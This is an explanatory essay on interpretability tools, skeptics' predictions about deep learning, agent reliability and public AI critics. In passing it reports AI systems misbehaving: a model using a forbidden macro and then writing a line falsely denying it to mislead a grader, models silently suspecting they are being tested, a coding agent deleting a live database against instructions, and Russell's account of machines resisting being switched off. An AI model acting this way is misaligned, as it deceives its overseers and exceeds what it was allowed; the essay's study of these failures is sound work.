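Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic, and reading the answers alone would have revealed little about the cause. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided, on slight evidence, that the user's first language was not English. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and found them.

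In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a circuit graph supported this. A more worrying case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which used a macro in a task after being told not to, then added a line to its code saying it had not used one. Its written reasoning did not mention this, but the tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

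Interpretability can also reveal whether a model suspects it is being tested. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a 2026 summary of research, the descriptions showed unspoken suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, or two of 50, and both of those were conversations about designing evaluations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, says similar work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced his team's change of direction.

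The descriptions often contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the tool named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and check important findings by other means. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the numbers mean.

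Accurate rebuilding is a weak substitute for such a check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When training began with implausible descriptions, the finished tool rebuilt the internal numbers nearly as well as usual, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Rudin's complaint about imitations applies here too, since an explanation can pass the rebuilding test without being true. The case of the Russian answers is convincing because the researchers found the faulty training examples, which are evidence independent of the tool.

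### What would count as a guarantee

Small, readable models can support limited guarantees. A developer can require that the predicted risk never falls as a patient gets older, and anyone can confirm this from the graph. But this does not show that the formula suits its purpose. In slides from a 2022 talk, Caruana notes that the unrepaired pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer, because asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide whom to treat, but only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthmatics can see why.

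For large language models, developers cannot give guarantees even about the model itself, such as a proof that it no longer knows how to carry out a cyberattack. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget such material, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only asked the models questions could easily mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge. Looking inside the models helped expose the fault, but finding one hidden piece of knowledge does not show that there are no others.

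Anthropic reached a similar limit in September 2026, when it investigated how Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Its checks before release had not shown that the models could behave so badly, and it could not identify a single root cause. Interpretability is now part of such investigations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published that December, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to monitoring models and tracing unwanted behavior. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read.

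The critics were right that nobody can fully explain a neural network, although researchers can now explain some failures well enough to fix them. A readable model is often the better choice for patient records and similar data. For photographs and translation, the older methods were far less accurate, and most were too large for anyone to check completely.

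## How the skeptics' predictions turned out

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten challenges that deep learning had not met, including brittleness, superficial learning, trouble with new combinations, and the difficulty of explaining neural networks. The list predates the first GPT, so it is a good test of what the skeptics got right. Marcus called deep learning one tool among many, but he did not want to go back to older methods. He admitted that programs built from symbols and rules had often proved brittle too. Still, he thought deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and that researchers would have to combine it with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that handles unfamiliar problems as flexibly as a person does.

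### Ten challenges from 2018

Nine of Marcus's ten headings include the words "thus far", so they describe the networks of 2018, mostly accurately. The table shows whether each fault lasted, which is a fair test because Marcus concluded that the faults called for different kinds of solutions.

| Marcus's challenge | Kind of objection | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks need too much data and cannot learn an idea from a definition | Ceiling | Half overtaken. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network interpreted invented words from a few examples, but training a speech recognizer still takes hundreds of times more speech than a child hears. |
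| What they learn is shallow and does not transfer | Ceiling | Largely overtaken. The best models score 70% or more on unfamiliar games, though top Go programs still lose to odd tactics. |
| They have no natural way to handle nested structure | Ceiling | Overtaken in large models, which solved SCAN by working in steps. Small models still fail. |
| They struggle with inferences that go beyond the text | Ceiling | Overtaken for everyday questions. |
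| They are not transparent | Neither, since it concerns what people can understand | Borne out. Developers can trace some faults but cannot explain a whole model. |
| They make little use of prior knowledge, including common sense | Ceiling | Overtaken. Models pick up everyday knowledge from text. |
| They cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Ceiling | Unsettled. Models trained on hospital records still learn misleading correlations, but correct answers about causes cannot refute a claim about what is "inherent". |
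| They assume a stable world | Tail | Borne out, but the losses have shrunk. CLIP copes with new photographs, and does badly on drawings if it has trained on none. |
| Their answers cannot be fully trusted | Tail | Borne out. Slightly altered images still fool classifiers, and Claude Fable 5.2 got about 12% of a set of hard factual questions wrong. |
| They are hard to engineer with | Tail | Borne out. Nobody can guarantee how a large model will behave on new inputs. |

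Most of the ceiling objections, which held that networks could not do something at all, have proved wrong, while the tail objections, which held that networks would still fail in some cases, have held up. But Marcus did not sort his challenges this way, and anyone who sorts them now may be swayed by knowing how they turned out. Some are easy to classify from his wording. He placed commonsense problems outside the scope of deep learning, which is a ceiling objection, but described networks as good at much of a task "yet easily fooled", which is a tail objection. Others are harder to classify. His evidence on transfer included a program that played the Atari game Breakout well until researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and this could support either kind of objection.

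Marcus illustrated the lack of common sense with questions that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning, and he took them as a sign that "entirely different sorts of tools" were needed. He also asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote that no training set would provide the answer.

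Chatbots now answer all of these easily, but that proves little because the questions have been on the web for years and a model may have trained on them. Marcus's later lists provide better evidence. In January 2020 he published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 could solve most of those problems. He then published 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 could solve most of them. He was right about what each model got wrong, but the failures did not have the lasting cause he suspected.

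### Two older worries that faded

One traditional objection was that neural network training can stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that every small change makes worse even though a much better setting exists. Support vector machines avoid this problem, which was a respectable reason to prefer them. In 2018 Marcus mentioned the problem only in passing, writing that experts avoided it "to reasonably good effect".

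A rough calculation suggests why large networks seldom get stuck. A point where the error is level is a local minimum only if the error rises in every direction. If the error were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, the chance of it rising in every direction would be one in four with two weights, about one in a million with 20, and practically zero with AlexNet's 60 million. Real directions are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a larger network can have more ways to keep improving.

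The other worry was overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. AlexNet had about 50 adjustable numbers for every training photograph. Classical statistics gave good reason to expect such a model to overfit, and Geman and colleagues had warned in 1992 that flexible networks depend strongly on the particular examples used to train them. AlexNet's designers reduced the risk by also training it on shifted, mirrored and brightened copies of the photographs. It then won the ImageNet contest, which tested it on photographs it had never seen.

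Large networks can memorize. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training pictures random labels, and standard networks learned them all, although there was no pattern to find. With the real labels, the same kinds of network did well on new pictures, so the ability to memorize did not stop them from learning something general. Memorization still causes narrower problems. For example, the translation systems that Raunak and colleagues tested hallucinated on sentences they had memorized.

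### What happened to the wall

Marcus made his best-known prediction in the title of a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He was responding to a 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as its size, data and computing power grow. He recalled in Fortune (2025) that some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. He objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that the trends were empirical and might not hold forever.

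Both points were reasonable. The trends concern prediction error, and no formula can use that to predict how well a model will write a contract or find a bug. But scores on hard new tests kept rising, so progress had not hit a wall in the ordinary sense. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

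François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wrote in December 2017 that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech, a remark quoted at the start of Marcus's 2018 paper. He was right about ImageNet, the standard vision benchmark, where the error rate had little further to fall. But large gains were still to come on less familiar material, where CLIP and Whisper each made less than half as many errors as the earlier networks their developers compared them with.

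Mathematics is a harder test for the claim that models only repeat their training data, because an open problem has no known solution to memorize. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that a general model, not fine-tuned for mathematics, produced the solution without human input. The next month, Nature reported on First Proof, a test for which ten mathematicians each contributed a question they had solved but not published, so that a model could not have seen the answer.

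That summer, OpenAI tested an early version of Astra on mathematics problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade (Willison, 2026, *1st August 2026*). It solved ten of them, for less than $2,000 each, and OpenAI published versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Willison noted that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had tried without success. Ten solutions are enough to refute a claim that such systems cannot do original mathematics, but without the number of failures we can't tell how often an attempt succeeds.

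Marcus has mostly stood by the essay. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (Marcus, 2024), he went through it point by point and marked nearly every item "still true", including the claim that deep learning systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors". He said he would slightly soften the title. He gave no error rate for 2022 or 2024, so a reader cannot tell whether the errors had become rarer. In a later essay, he conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web searches, might work.

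Marcus also objects that people misremember the essay's argument. In a post on X, he said it was about whether scaling language models alone would lead to AGI, not about AI's upper limits. He counts Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as the kind of neurosymbolic hybrid he recommended, because it combines a neural network with symbolic tools such as a code interpreter.

This narrower claim may be right, but it is now hard to test. Developers made models larger but also trained them to reason in steps and gave them tools, so nobody knows how far scaling alone would have gone. The proposed remedy has also become broader. In 2018 Marcus suggested building "microprocessor-like operations into neural networks", whereas Claude Code uses a standard neural network that runs ordinary programs outside itself. If Claude Code counts as a hybrid, almost every current agent does too.

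### Predictions with dates

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a greater risk of being visibly wrong by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on January 1, 2018, and promising to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his predictions held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic, though many readers had thought him very pessimistic.

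His success on AI depends partly on generous scoring. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas already in print. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction because ChatGPT took off in 2023 and the key paper dates from 2017. The timing was good, but language models are deep learning, as his own description of their many-layered networks shows. He admits that he did not foresee that it would be language models, and that a year earlier he had expected neurosymbolic AI.

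Many of Brooks's other predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given date. He wrote that, before 2025, no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house, and none had done so by 2026. Such a prediction fails only if the invention arrives before the stated date, so it is correct even if the invention never arrives. It still carried some risk at a time when robotics companies were promising much faster progress. Brooks's caution about robot hands and household robots has held up better than most skepticism about language and reasoning.

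On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 / 22,000).

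Many people can do several of the tasks, such as following a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others require accuracy, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, or 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The last three are a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human help. Brundage would need one of these three to win even if AI managed the other seven. An early group of 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

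Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and the review *2025 in AI predictions* scores this as correct. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number solved that September at "approximately zero", though he has a stake in the count and did not go through the tasks one by one. His estimate already looked low by November, since ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task and OpenAI's Lean proofs resemble a task that involves converting published proofs into a form a computer can check. But neither meets the terms as written, and judging is more than a year away.

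*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is the largest attempt to grade Marcus. It used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of his posts since May 2022 and score them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Marcus did best on specific technical criticism. In a discussion reproduced on frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that 57% of 120 claims about hallucination were supported, while 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble were contradicted. The evidence was strongest against claims that deep learning was hitting a wall.

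The percentages deserve little weight because language models graded claims about language models, and no person checked the verdicts. Critics in the discussion on frontpage found that the main data file gave no reasons or sources for its verdicts, and davegoldblatt agreed that it was closer to a structured first draft. Some of the claims marked as supported were trivial, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. Each claim counts equally, so a few dozen safe remarks can outweigh one wrong prediction about the whole field.

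Verdicts on these predictions can also go out of date. By November 2026, technology shares were falling sharply, and Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that the bubble seemed to have popped. The claims about a bubble that looked wrong in March may look better now, though a fall in share prices is a poor measure of what the models can do.

Optimists have a mixed record too. As of September 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) listed five settled predictions. The only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which probably makes optimists look worse. *Recent AI progress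 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public, AI experts and forecasters with strong records had all expected too little progress. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and they overestimated it only slightly.

### How reliable agents have become

Marcus's surviving objections concern reliability, which ordinary benchmarks measure poorly because they usually report one average from one attempt at each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each one five times on every task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working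 with files. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency, which shows whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries the same task. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

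outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time therefore scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. The table compares this score with the agent's chances of succeeding at least once in five attempts and of succeeding all five times.

| Success rate per attempt | Outcome consistency | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
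| 20% | 0.36 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | over 99.999% | 95% |

An agent with an 80% success rate can clearly do the task, but there is still a good case that nobody should rely on it. Much of the public argument about AI is between people who focus on different columns of this table.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose a great deal. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled tool failures well when the researchers introduced them, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

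Other measures improved more. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. Their confidence did not always separate right answers from wrong ones better than before, and on GAIA some of the newest models had become worse at this. Recent models were also much less likely to break a task's rules by, for example, changing a booking without permission. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, but they can do a lot of damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

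Users may meet fewer failures than before even though the overall gain is small. The table shows that an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from perfect consistency to zero. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately kept consistency separate from accuracy, so real progress can lower the score. They acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and relied on a language model to judge violations. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than the leading systems of late 2026.

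### How rare errors become hard limits

Capability ceilings and reliability tails are connected, because a long task has many steps and one uncorrected error can ruin it. If each of a task's n steps succeeds independently with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability qⁿ.

| Success rate per step | Task of 100 steps | Task of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
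| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong would almost never finish a 1,000-step task, so someone who tested it only on such tasks might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether. The models that failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at around eight disks may be an example. The solution takes 255 moves, so a model that gets 99% of its moves right would finish 8% of the time. Reducing its error rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that to 77%.

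An agent can get the same benefit by catching its errors. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This may help explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a test.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one unusual event can cause many at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. These requests had caused no trouble when they were occasional. Brooks recounts that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked intersections.

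### Whether a claim about rare failures can be wrong

The skeptics appear to have been wrong about the limits of what AI could do. Their predictions that it would still fail in rare cases have held up better, but many of those could hardly have turned out wrong. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predictions* quotes his forecasts that pure language models "will still hallucinate" and "will still make stupid errors". A model that invented one fact in a million answers would fulfill the first forecast, even though it would be more reliable than any person.

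Marcus could fairly reply that present error rates are nowhere near as low as one in a million, and that companies are selling these systems for work where errors matter. That is a good reason for caution, but it makes the dispute about the error rate. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) comes closer to discussing that rate. He accepts that reliability may be improving, but argues that it may not improve fast enough to justify the money invested. Events could prove this wrong, though he does not say how fast would be enough.

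Even a stated rate can take many tasks to test. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a serious failure less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive tasks without one, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. If an agent safely completed five runs of the 26 tasks in τ-bench, or 130 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 2%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the runs repeat the same tasks. One case is enough to show that such failures still happen, so a developer who says they no longer do needs far more evidence than a critic who says they do.

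Some skeptics did make specific predictions. Moore calculated how many hours of speech a recognizer would need, and Koehn expected researchers to solve most problems of neural translation to some degree within three years. In the bet with Brundage, a system passes the proof-conversion task only if it succeeds on all 20 papers. A system that converts 90% of papers correctly would pass about 12% of the time, and one that converts 99% correctly would pass about 82%.

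## Skeptics who became public critics of AI

From 2021 on, several well-known skeptics took their objections from research papers to newspapers, books and government hearings. They made two different arguments. The first, about unreliability, was that AI does not work as advertised, so the harm comes from hype and misuse. The second, about control, was that AI does work, keeps getting more capable, and may become impossible for people to control. People worried about unreliability usually want companies to disclose faults and pay for the damage they cause, while those worried about control may want companies to stop building more powerful systems.

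### Emily Bender and the "stochastic parrots"

A year after the octopus argument, Bender published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics research team. The four used "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning.

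Much of the paper's practical argument holds regardless of one's view of meaning. Readers assume that fluent text comes from someone who meant it, so they trust it too easily. The paper recounts how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translator turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and her co-authors warned that larger models could produce long passages so coherent that readers would see no sign of an error. Later studies of neural translation found errors of this kind.

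"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objected that developers were collecting more text from the web than anyone could document, and that this text overrepresented the people who post the most. Google managers told Timnit Gebru, a co-author, to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She left in December 2020, which she called a firing and Google called a resignation. Two months later, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, for what it said were breaches of its conduct and security rules.

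In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna turned from language models to the industry that sells them. They argue that people who predict catastrophe from superhuman machines help promote the industry's products, as enthusiasts do, because both groups exaggerate what the products can do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She writes that the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues chose it for a 1955 grant proposal to tie together diverse problems and appeal to a funder. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate, and transcribe speech.

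This warning is useful because a program's success with proteins is no evidence that a chatbot's medical advice is sound. However, some of the categories have since merged. Translation researchers, for example, have mostly switched to large language models.

### Noam Chomsky's essay

The linguist Noam Chomsky had dismissed statistical models of language since the 1950s. In March 2023 he published "The False Promise of ChatGPT" in The New York Times with fellow linguist Ian Roberts and AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They argued that the human mind looks for explanations and needs little data, whereas ChatGPT finds patterns in enormous amounts of data. They also called the program morally indifferent because it would not take a position of its own. Their criticism is a version of the unreliability argument, but it rests more on a theory of the mind than on records of failures, and the essay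 proposed no regulation.

The essay suggested that such programs might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to other people, rather than that other people cannot talk to him. Current chatbots interpret the sentence correctly.

The other claim was that these programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, and so reveal nothing about human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions unlike any human language, including one that moved a verb's ending four words to the right. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, though some of the differences were small. This result counts against the claim as stated, but it does not show that the models learn as children do.

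### Gary Marcus in Washington

Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of his statement, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, concerned the "inherent unreliability of current systems". He gave the example of a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He compared the systems to "bulls in a china shop: powerful, reckless, and difficult to control", and said that even their makers did not entirely understand them.

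Marcus thought a system could be hard to control because it was unreliable. He was not warning about a superior intelligence, since he told the senators that AGI was not close and might take 50 years. He pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model write code and use the internet by itself, and warned of "drastic and difficult-to-predict security consequences".

He asked for independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and for an international research organization on AI safety. When a senator pressed him for concrete proposals, he also asked for money to make models more trustworthy, "rather than just funding models to be bigger", as Hygo News quotes him. Altman also wanted regulation, and suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain capability level.

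A month later, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) based a legal argument on an old technical complaint. He called generative AI techniques "black boxes" that can absorb people's work and reproduce it almost unchanged without credit, and concluded that Congress should update copyright law. In his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), he also demanded privacy, transparency, legal liability and independent oversight, and accused technology companies of manipulating the public and politicians.

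His statements in 2026 can seem to conflict. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) had summarized his view as being that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. In February 2026, *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* quoted him as saying the essay's author should "work from the facts rather than just trying to cause an alarm". But in June, Marcus warned on X of "tremendous harm" if the leading laboratories refused to slow down. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that by October he was predicting that AI would lead to deaths.

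These positions are compatible if causing harm takes less reliability than doing useful work. A program that succeeds once in 100 attempts is useless as a bank clerk, but a criminal who uses it against 1,000 banks can expect to break into about ten. This argument weakens as the success rate rises, because a program that breaks into most of its targets is dangerous because it is good at the task.

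In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation and a wave of hacking that October as harms of generative AI. He thinks it is now easy to argue that the technology has been "a net detriment to society". He grants that it has helped his friends, mainly with coding, and that it has affected jobs less than some people expected. But the essay does not estimate the size of the harms or the benefits.

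### Stuart Russell and the off switch

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. He built his career on programs that use probability and logic to reason under uncertainty. In 2023 he testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Marcus. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) reproduces his written statement, in which he said he had spent the last decade on the problem of control, which he defined as how people can keep power, forever, over machines that will become more powerful than they are.

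Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) traces the problem of controlling AI to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, which rarely covers everything people care about. The machine can then meet its objective in ways people don't want, which is reward hacking on a larger scale. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach its objective once it is off.

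Russell's remedy draws on his earlier work. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), he and three colleagues analyzed a machine that can act at once or wait for a person to approve the action. If U is the action's value to the person, the average value of each choice is

acting at once = E[U], waiting = E[max(U, 0)],

where E means the average over everything the machine considers possible. Suppose the machine thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the machine waits, and the person always judges correctly, only the good action goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The machine therefore does better by leaving the off switch in the person's hands.

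If the person judges wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5. Waiting stops being the better choice when the error rate reaches 40%. A machine that is already certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person ever makes a mistake. The calculation shows why uncertainty could make a machine accept correction, but not how to give a large language model the right kind of uncertainty or preserve it as the model learns.

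### Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), studied how people make analogies, such as working out how XYZ should change if ABC changes to ABD. In 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3's answers to his nonsense questions were "cluelessly clueless". He asked it, for example, when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it answered October 2016.

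A year later Hofstadter told an interviewer that progress had been so fast it caught him off guard. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes his comparison to "an oncoming tsunami". He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, and also feared that it would simply make people insignificant.

The design of the networks had surprised Hofstadter most. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes him as saying he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. His theory of the mind gave a central role to loops. A language model takes each word it produces as input before choosing the next, so the system as a whole does have a loop, and his surprise depends partly on how the system is described. He could have used this point to defend his theory, but he admitted instead that he had been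 naive.

Hofstadter's change of view was also less sudden than it looked. In 2014, when he feared that simple tricks might be enough to imitate human creativity, he told a room of Google engineers that he was "terrified". He also continued to argue that AI was unreliable. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports that in July 2023 he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as reliable authorities on it.

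### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The two arguments came together in an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit group that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said that not even the creators of these "digital minds" could understand or reliably control them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) lists Russell, Marcus and Yoshua Bengio among the confirmed signers. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks.

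The letter began by warning about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and the first source it cited was the "stochastic parrots" paper, which had argued that the appearance of intelligence was itself the danger. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called the risks in the letter hypothetical and blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should count heavily in present decisions. They wanted attention on existing harms, such as worker exploitation, the taking of data, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

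Gebru and colleagues were right that the letter cited their work for something it did not claim. Mitchell also made a good practical objection, quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. But their complaint that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms went too far. The signers had asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and had called for watermarks, audits and liability for harm. Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of these recommendations, including watermarks. The two groups disagreed more about the reasons for imposing requirements on companies than about the requirements themselves.

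No laboratory paused as the letter asked. That October, the Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, tried to bring the two sides together by proposing three American policies to address both present and future harms.

The Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. It did not address present harms. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". More than 134,000 people eventually signed.

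A prohibition on superintelligence would not stop a chatbot from inventing a harassment charge. It also assumes that companies are on a path to superintelligence, a claim Bender and Hanna regard as part of the sales pitch. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* presented the statement as evidence of how divided the field had become.

### What researchers expected from scale

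Doubts about scale are common among people who don't campaign publicly. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report by 24 researchers that included a survey of 475 people. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. About half were in North America.

Survey respondents rated how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Some coverage narrowed the question to language models, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question covered all current approaches, so the respondents' doubt was broader than the headline suggests.

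The wording is also ambiguous, because researchers disagree on what AGI is, and a respondent could have counted training a model to reason in steps as either a current approach or a new one. Progress since the survey has not come from scale alone, so it does not directly test the respondents' answer. Most respondents shared this doubt, so it was not limited to a few displaced experts. The survey is weaker evidence that the doubt is correct, since Todd's comparison of forecasts found that AI experts had recently underestimated progress.

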